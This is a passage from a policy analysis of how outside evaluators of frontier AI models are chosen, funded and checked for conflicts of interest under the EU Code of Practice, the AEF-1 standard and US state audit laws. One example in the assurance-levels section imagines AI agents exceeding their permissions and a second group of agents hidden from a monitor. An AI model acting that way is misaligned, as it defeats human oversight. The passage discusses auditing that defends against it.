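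This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model, because a second round of tests would probably add little. But the company makes the comparison itself, and the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. A model from early 2025 can qualify as the reference because of its release date, so a company could skip outside tests of a new model by comparing it with an old one that only its own staff had tested.

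An exempt model that has completed the rest of its assessment can apparently serve as the reference for its successor, so small increases in capability could also add up. After five versions, each only slightly more capable than the last, a model could be much more capable than the one outsiders tested. The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and can't ignore other signs of danger, but the Code doesn't require a comparison with the last version that outsiders tested.

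If a reference model loses its status, for example after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments it skipped. That is a long time for a model already on sale, since Anthropic, OpenAI and others now release new models several times a year.

The other exemption covers a company that can't find an adequately qualified independent evaluator. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it can go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risks are acceptable. A company that uses either exemption has to justify doing so in its Model Report.

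Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could block the release of a safe model. But the developer has some influence over whether its search for an evaluator succeeds, because it decides how much to pay, when to start looking and, at first, who is good enough. An evaluator might turn down a three-week job at short notice, and the developer could describe that as a failed search. Whether the AI Office accepts such an explanation depends largely on how closely it examines it.

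### A stronger version of a tested model

Suppose a signatory sells a model called Alder. An outside organisation evaluated it before release, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company has since trained Alder further. The new version, Alder 2, writes much better code and can work for far longer without help. Several steps decide whether it needs its own outside evaluation:

1. The company asks whether Alder's abilities have changed materially. More training, new tools or more computing power per answer can all bring about such a change. Alder 2 clearly differs enough, so the company must update its Model Report and complete a new full assessment before releasing it. A minor bug fix would end the matter here.

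2. It decides which parts of the old assessment still apply, since the Code doesn't make it repeat those. It could reuse a recent review of the scientific literature. Alder's test scores are weaker evidence, because Alder 2 can do things that Alder couldn't.

3. It checks whether Alder can serve as a safe reference model. Alder has been through the full assessment and the company built it, so the answer is yes unless something has since gone wrong, such as a serious incident.

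4. It compares the two versions for each risk. For cyberattacks, Alder 2 scores much higher on hacking tests and might be able to run an attack for a whole day unaided, which Alder couldn't do. The exemption fails. For biological weapons, Alder 2's score might be the same as before. But its general abilities count here too, and they have improved by more than a negligible or minor amount. The exemption therefore probably fails for this risk as well.

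5. It looks for qualified, independent evaluators for these risks. The organisation that tested Alder could return, since the Code has no limit on repeat work, provided that it hasn't become dependent on the company. If a proper search finds nobody, the company can rely on the second exemption.

6. The evaluators test Alder 2, and the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it thinks they aren't, it can't go ahead. If the evaluators think they aren't but the company disagrees, the Code lets the company release the model, though it must explain its reasons to the AI Office.

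A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight working weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A company that releases a stronger model every few months would need to start looking for evaluators during training or keep some on standby. Keeping evaluators on standby is practical, but it lets them grow familiar with the company, which is the problem that the ten-year cap for platform auditors addresses.

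If the company had instead made a smaller version of Alder with equal or lower scores and the same safeguards, it could probably have stopped at step 4. The Code's requirements are fairly demanding for obvious jumps in ability, but borderline cases depend more on the company's judgement of what counts as "minor" or "material".

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

In March 2025, before the Code was final, the Commission was building a network of evaluators to help define how companies should test models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission might also draw on the network for a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers that it or companies could hire.

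The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) invited experts to an online workshop on what developers should require of outside evaluators under the Code. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience of testing models, and experts from 19 of them attended the workshop on 15 July.

There the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It wants evaluators to know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The independence criterion closely follows the Code's definition. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states the aim as developing and communicating at least parts of such a scoring system.

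Participants gave positive feedback but raised questions and concerns. They suggested ways to clarify the scoring and commented on how to score financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October. The Office presents its answers as current views that may change as the field develops, so the proposal isn't yet a settled standard for companies or evaluators.

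Financial and management independence are hard to score because they come in degrees. An evaluator might receive no fee but rely on free computing credits, or take a large fee from one developer but earn most of its income elsewhere. A numerical score can reflect these differences better than a pass or fail.

A single total score could hide a serious conflict of interest. For example, an organisation might score nine out of ten for expertise but two for independence, because a developer provides most of its income. Its average could match that of a fairly skilled organisation with few ties to developers. The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so a scoring system consistent with it would need a minimum score for each.

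If that minimum is very high, outsiders could also test fewer models, because companies could more easily show that they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A very low minimum would let companies choose a friendly evaluator and still meet the Code. A public score might make it harder for a company to reject a capable evaluator without good reason. The Office's choice of experts has a drawback, since experienced evaluators know best which standards are practical but may have to meet those standards themselves.

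### What the Commission can do itself

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can therefore commission an evaluation without letting the developer choose or direct the evaluator.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it first consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states. These evaluations aren't a routine step before launch, so most models could reach the market without one.

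The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. During their term, members can't work for a developer of general-purpose AI models or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

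The European Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission selects them and what technical access developers must provide. The AI Office kept these experts out of its July workshop, so its scoring proposal doesn't cover them.

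According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the March 2026 draft of the implementing act would have let the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code, the computers that run it and any level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also have told the developer to switch off logging that might record what the evaluators did. Under the Code, by contrast, evaluators have to rely mainly on the developer's promise not to store or analyse their tests.

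The draft was weaker on independence. The Commission would have had to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that experts shared with developers, and any contracts between them, over the previous 12 months. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected that the Commission only had to take these ties "into account" and that experts didn't have to declare their interests. He also said the draft left out other ties, including research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards.

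Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, compared the draft with rules for other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests over the previous five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations. Both also work in older fields with many more specialists, as Uuk acknowledged, so copying their rules straight away could exclude much of the available talent.

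His solution was to be lenient about past ties at first. Until August 2028, someone could leave a developer and immediately start evaluating models for the Commission. After that date, a conflicting tie to any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert, and the Commission would also consider older ties to the company under evaluation, going back three years. Throughout, experts could have no current ties to developers and would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for one.

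This would bring in experienced people quickly, but a former employee may still feel loyal to old colleagues or hold a firm view of the company's methods. The psychological research on auditors suggests that such a person could be biased without noticing. The 12-month wait afterwards is easier to defend at any stage, because it makes a job offer less useful as a reward for a favourable report without excluding anyone for where they used to work.

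Uuk also noted that the draft set no minimum length for evaluations and did not require publication of results. He wanted the Commission to publish summaries without trade secrets. Otherwise, the public might know less about a government evaluation than about METR's work with Anthropic, even though the government has much more power to get information.

After a bad result, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The March draft also included urgent temporary measures, which could have kept a model off the market if an initial review found signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation have no comparable enforcement powers behind them.

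The Commission still needs people who can evaluate models. In July 2025 the Code's chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and urged the Commission to copy the British institute's higher pay and faster recruitment. Outside experts can do some of the work, but the Office needs enough skilled staff of its own to choose them, check their results and defend its conclusions against a developer that knows the model much better.

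### Developers that did not sign

The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55, but can show compliance by other adequate means. It doesn't have to follow Appendix 3.5, make a public call for evaluators or give them 20 business days.

It isn't clear whether such a company could rely entirely on its own staff. Article 55 and the recital seem to allow it. But the AI Office calls outside evaluators a key element in assessing systemic risk and traces their role to Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to assess and reduce those risks. A developer that used no outsiders would probably have to persuade the Office that its own tests were just as reliable.

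The Commission has the same powers over companies that didn't sign as over those that did. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, whether or not they signed. For newer models, a developer that tests only in-house risks giving the AI Office too little information to judge compliance, which is one of the grounds on which the Office can evaluate the model itself.

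## How evaluators are chosen and checked for conflicts of interest, 2025 to 2026

The European Code requires outside evaluators to be independent, but someone must still identify each evaluator's ties to the developer and decide whether they are acceptable. Unless a regulator hires the evaluator, the evaluator and the developer do this themselves, and both usually want the work to go ahead. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

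In December 2025 a group of evaluators published their own standard, AEF-1. A year later Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, listed the ties he thought it missed, and he was right about most of them.

### From the search to the contract

A developer can find candidates by inviting organisations it already knows, as most have done, or by advertising, as the Code expects before a company claims that it can't find a qualified evaluator. Inviting is quicker, but it lets a developer sound out several evaluators and pick the one likely to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. If all evaluators insisted on the same access and publication rights, a developer couldn't choose one for demanding less, but it could still choose one with a reputation for leniency, as the plants in Gujarat could.

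When no single organisation knows enough about every subject being tested, such as both pathogens and computer networks, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium. Every organisation involved then needs screening, because a subcontractor with ties to the developer can bias the findings of the biology tests it designs, even if the lead organisation has no such ties.

Screening starts by checking who owns the evaluator, who sits on its board, who funds it and what else it sells to the developer. Ties to rival developers matter too, since an evaluator with a stake in a competitor has a reason to be too harsh. It makes sense to finish this step before anyone sees confidential material.

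The people who will do the work then declare their own interests. A useful declaration covers jobs, consulting, shares, job offers and close relationships over a stated number of years. PNAS, a scientific journal that Bak-Coleman cites as a model, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. With a fixed period, people don't have to judge whether an old job still matters.

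METR uses a more open-ended test, according to its policy as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff record any potential conflict in full, along with how the person contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust" in the result. This test can catch ties that nobody thought to put on a form. It also takes account of the person's role, since a former employee who maintains the testing software can do less damage than one who writes the conclusions. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider, and the experiments on auditors' bias suggest that they may imagine someone too much like themselves.

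If a declaration reveals a tie, the evaluator can respond in several ways:

| Remedy | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Describes the tie in the report | The bias may remain, and readers have to guess how much to discount the findings |
| Recusal | Keeps the person off all or part of the work | A small team may lose its only expert |
| Divestment | Has the person sell the shares | Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and nobody can sell a friendship |
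| Refusal | Turns the job down | The developer may find nobody else qualified |

Recusal can be partial. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write joint medical guidelines, let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators rarely vote, but a team could let a former employee of the developer explain how its systems work while other people rate the risks and write the conclusions. Colleagues might still defer to the former employee, so partial recusal suits moderate ties better than severe ones.

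The contract should settle who controls the report, what other work the evaluator can do for the developer, and what happens if a new tie appears. One public example of a conflict clause is in the European Commission's general conditions for service contracts. It requires the contractor to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts of interest, notify the Commission in writing of any situation that could become one, and act immediately to correct it. The Commission can check the correction and require further action, and the contractor must pass the duty on to subcontractors. In 2025 the AI Office sought bidders for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. A clause like this suits such work because a firm could start negotiating with a developer a month after winning a contract with the Office. But the general conditions don't list forbidden ties or set a waiting period, so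 much depends on how the official who reads the notice judges the situation.

Even a fixed fee can compromise an evaluator's independence if payment depends on the developer's approval. For example, if the last third is due only once the developer has "accepted" the report, the developer can withhold that money while it argues over the wording, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften the report. Paying on a set date, or on delivery of a report that covers the agreed questions, avoids this.

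An evaluator's ties to a company can also change during an assessment. METR was still assessing Anthropic's research in October 2026. The company was then preparing for what could be the largest stock market launch ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An investor's stake or a job offer that includes shares can become much more valuable in such a period. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Declarations of interest could work the same way, with a new one due before the evaluator writes its conclusions and another before it publishes them.

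### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows why the timing of a disclosure matters. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians had written for it. Epoch kept most of the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

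Many readers first learned in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known either. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems, whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see, to check the results independently.

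Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December result doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, and may have given it more computing power and used different problems.

Even so, because the disclosure came late, mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to write problems for OpenAI. Readers saw OpenAI's reported score of 25 per cent without knowing that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Epoch couldn't disclose the funding after signing because the contract forbade it. An evaluator that wants to be open about its funding therefore has to insist on the right to disclose it during negotiations, and turn down the contract if the funder demands secrecy.

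### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its writers therefore knew from experience what developers will and won't agree to, but they also had an interest in conditions that their own organisations could meet.

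The standard runs to about 19 pages and sets conditions for independence, access and transparency. Its full title describes these conditions as "minimum", so an evaluation must at least meet them to be called independent. It ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their findings.

The independence conditions are in section 2, and Bak-Coleman quotes the main ones. The condition in section 2.2 is that "the system provider" (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."

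Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Among the more specific items that follow, item 3 covers shares in the evaluator owned by the developer or a competitor, and item 5 covers staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

An evaluator fails AEF-1 if the developer controls it. If the developer owns only a small share of the evaluator, or someone works for both, the evaluator seems able to pass by disclosing this. Readers can then judge for themselves, but few can tell how much a 5 per cent shareholding would influence a report.

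The AI Evaluator Forum set a stricter standard in its September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators. Evaluators should now "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts, not just disclose them. The Forum cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that companies should adopt more widely, but acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary".

The letter also lists early users of AEF-1: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health; METR, for its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, for its principles. This is a modest record after nine months, and Transluce and METR had been closely involved with the standard from the start. But the published checklists are useful even to opponents. Bak-Coleman could point to gaps in METR's answers because METR had published those answers.

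### Assurance levels and stricter safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published a month after AEF-1, goes further on several points. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and some work for organisations that would gain from a bigger market for audits. Not all of the authors endorse every claim.

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. They also want cooling-off periods for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. AEF-1's question about current employment covers neither case.

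They would also add outside enforcement. An accreditation programme would certify auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialties, and their proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public studies of audit quality. By contrast, evaluators who use AEF-1 fill in their own checklists, and the main sanction for a bad answer is being noticed by someone such as Bak-Coleman.

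Their assurance levels concern a separate matter, which is how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, mostly with information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
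| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system detects any AI agent that exceeds its permissions. An AAL-1 auditor might read the company's description of the system and its test results. At AAL-2, the auditor could also inspect internal records and interview the people who respond to alerts. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to detect whether the company had doctored the records or hidden a second group of agents from the monitor, which no one can yet do reliably.

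A high level of assurance can't make up for a conflict of interest. Independence often matters more when an auditor has deep access, because the public can't see much of what the auditor saw, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research.

### Who pays, and what they can take away

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. There are four main options, and each leaves someone with influence over the evaluator:

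| Who pays | What it achieves | Who can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company that creates the risk covers the cost | The developer, by not hiring the evaluator again |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator can refuse the developer's money | Donors, who may own shares in developers |
| A pooled fund | Developers pay but don't choose the evaluator | Whoever runs the fund |
| A public body | The evaluator needs neither fees nor donations | Politicians who set the budget |

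METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, is the best-known evaluator that relies on philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026. Its reported funding for 2024 was $13.6 million. Protos doubles the new figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which could mislead because donors often spread a commitment over several years and may not repeat it. Either way, METR could probably still pay its staff if it lost every developer's goodwill.

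METR would find it harder to replace developers' in-kind support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and "tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them after a bad report could disrupt unrelated work.

An evaluator's donors may have interests of their own. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged on social media that METR depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy holds a stake in Anthropic. According to Protos, Forbes had put the stake at up to 0.8 per cent. That could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass claimed that the stake helps fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR. Protos did not check his claims.

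Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. These replies address personal enrichment, but a foundation that holds shares has more to give away when they rise, so people who care about its grants could still prefer good news about the company.

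How much this matters depends on facts the dispute didn't settle, especially the share of METR's income that comes from donors with large stakes in developers. METR could easily ignore such a donor's displeasure if the share is 2 per cent, but if it is 60 per cent, a reasonable outsider might well trust its reports less, which is the test METR sets itself. METR could largely resolve the matter by publishing the figure.

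Pooled funding would avoid some of these problems. Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV inspection bodies as a model and want trusted institutions in place before AI causes its first disaster. The TÜV grew out of associations that steam boiler owners formed in the 1860s after a series of explosions. The owners paid jointly for inspections, so an inspector who failed one boiler didn't lose his whole income.

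AI has far fewer developers than Germany had boiler owners. If five companies supply nearly all of a fund, each has a lot of influence over it, particularly if contributions are voluntary. A compulsory levy with independent trustees would be more robust but would need a law. The same is true of full public funding, and governments may also cut the budget or struggle to match private salaries.

### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

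In his November 2026 post, Bak-Coleman traced how the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He also traced how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, had earlier advised OpenAI and worked at a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if a charity built on oil money paid for the environmental inspectors of BP and Shell.

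He expected people to answer that some of the investors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. He argued that public trust depends on the whole structure, whatever the individuals intend. This is a serious point, since an independent evaluation is supposed to convince people who don't already trust the company. But a map of connections shows only where influence could flow, not how much there is.

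METR's conduct is some evidence against the strongest version of his claim, that these evaluations are "clearly captured". METR publicly challenged Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026 and again in November, when the company was about to sell shares to the public. A fully captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this. But METR also agreed with Anthropic both times that the overall risk was low, and a milder bias is hard to rule out.

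People involved in the forum responded to the November post by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and, on 3 December, published a second post listing loopholes.

Bak-Coleman's best evidence concerns jobs. AEF-1's checklist question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so he is right that it leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He gives three examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and METR didn't mention his earlier job in its checklist. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote the Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. And one member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

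In the Anthropic case, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally true. Bak-Coleman's linked source for the job discussions is METR's own disclosures page, so METR evidently told readers more than the question required. That is to its credit, but disclosure is the mildest remedy. Full recusal would have been safer, because someone negotiating for a job has an unusually direct reason to please the company.

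AEF-1 is slightly stricter than its checklist, because section 2.4 also sets a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Recent employment at the developer would surely count as a potential conflict. But evaluators have to recognise this for themselves, and someone in a hurry will answer only the specific questions. Adding "or in the past four years" to the employment question would easily fix this.

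His criticism about competitors is also valid, because Section 2.2 bars control only by the developer under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator without breaching that clause, provided the evaluator disclosed any shares the rival held. His example is Goodfire, which evaluates OpenAI from the inside and took investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

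On family ties, the standard appears to cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a brother evaluating his sister's company, and says no specific question would reveal this. A question about parents, siblings and former partners would cover such cases. Friendships are harder to cover, because the field is so small that nearly everyone qualified has friends at the companies. A rule that included all of them would produce long declarations that few people read.

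AEF-1 also has no specific question about donors' holdings. An evaluator could reasonably ask its largest donors, such as those who provide more than a tenth of its budget, whether they have a substantial stake in a developer it tests. A rule covering every donor and holding would be impractical, since anyone with a pension fund probably owns a little of Google or Microsoft.

Future access is the hardest problem on Bak-Coleman's list. Almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so readers would learn nothing from a declaration of that hope. He concludes, correctly, that AEF-1 can't address the problem, but no conflict-of-interest form could. The remedy has to bind the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract covering several models would also help, because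 the evaluator could criticise the first model without losing access to the second.

### A worked example

Suppose Fenwick, an invented nonprofit, agrees to test a model from a developer called Tarn. Fenwick's lead evaluator left Tarn six months ago and sold her shares. A donor who provides half of Fenwick's budget owns a large stake in Tarn. Tarn also gives Fenwick free credits, which Fenwick uses for this evaluation and its other research.

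| Tie | Does AEF-1 bar it? | Must Fenwick disclose it? | A stronger remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead's old job | No | Under the general duty, but the employment question misses it | A year's wait, or a role that excludes the conclusions |
| The donor's stake | No, unless it gives Tarn control of Fenwick | Under the general duty if Fenwick knows of it, but no specific question covers it | Ask major donors about their holdings, publish the answer and find other funding |
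| The free credits | Only if they amount to financial control | Probably, under the general duty | A fixed amount in advance, for this evaluation only |

AEF-1 therefore does not bar any of Fenwick's three ties outright. Fenwick would disclose all three if it were careful, but it could instead answer the employment question with a truthful "No", skip the rest and still describe its evaluation as independent.

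Fenwick would fail section 2.2 if Tarn could appoint most of its board. It might also fail if it would have to close without the credits. If the lead still worked for Tarn one day a week, the answer to the employment question would be "Yes", so readers would know, but AEF-1 would apparently still let her lead the evaluation.

METR's test gives a stricter result because it considers the ties together with the lead's role. An outsider might accept a former Tarn employee on the team, or a donor who owns Tarn shares. But the same outsider would probably trust the report less if told that the person writing the conclusions had recently worked for Tarn and that half her salary came from one of its shareholders. Fenwick could put someone else in charge and keep her as a technical adviser.

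Suppose Tarn offers her a job in the third week of testing. Her original declaration and the reasoning that made her acceptable as an adviser are now out of date. Fenwick should take her off the evaluation, have a colleague recheck her work, and give the date of the offer in its report. AEF-1's specific questions would prompt these steps only if she started at Tarn before the evaluation ended.

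## Audit laws and bills in the United States, 2021 to 2026

AEF-1 binds only evaluators who choose to follow it. American legislators began writing compulsory rules for AI auditors in 2021, starting with audits of software used in hiring. Later laws cover developers of frontier models, but none enacted so far requires them to let outsiders test a model before release.

### New York City's bias audits

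The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer can't use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

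The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool picks 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer that publishes a bad result from continuing to use the tool.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules don't specify who chooses the auditor, and they allow a former vendor employee who never worked on the tool to do the audit, even if she left only a month earlier.

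For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit that they could find.

This low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, may have posted an audit on a page that the students missed, or may use a tool that the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance",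 because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

The New York State Comptroller had better access to the city's records for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). From July 2023 to June 2025, the department responsible for the law received only two complaints about hiring tools. It examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which failed to route three-quarters of them correctly.

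Those 17 cases were only potential violations, but the gap suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard. Waiting for complaints was also unlikely to work, since rejected candidates seldom know that a tool scored them. Later laws on frontier models avoid part of this problem by covering developers based on computing power and revenue, which makes it harder for a company to interpret the law in a way that exempts it.

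### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill, including whether they followed their own safety protocols. The state's Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted report, and a state agency would have written binding rules on the independence of audits.

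SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have judged that risk first, but the Attorney General could have sued to stop the release. An unfavorable audit report could have been evidence in such a suit, but it wouldn't have automatically blocked a release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

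Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law does not include this requirement. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can still comply if it reports that it used none.

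The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger because a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before earning much from customers.

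### The Illinois audit

Illinois used nearly the same definitions and restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference from the California and New York laws.

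The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and disclosures, which includes a requirement that the developer follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior people responsible for safety have enough power.

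The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside party test for biological risks before each release. The auditor can ask for the contract, the results and the minutes of the meeting where the results were considered. If the test never took place, the auditor should report a material deviation. But if the test took place and was too easy, the auditor may have no basis to report one, because the developer promised only a test.

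Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages those conflicts. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules leave several gaps. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares but may not cover a large consulting contract like the one that caused concern at Enron. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve one developer. A person who left the developer last month can work on the audit if the report discloses this, and can return to the developer afterwards. The developer also chooses the auditor and pays it directly.

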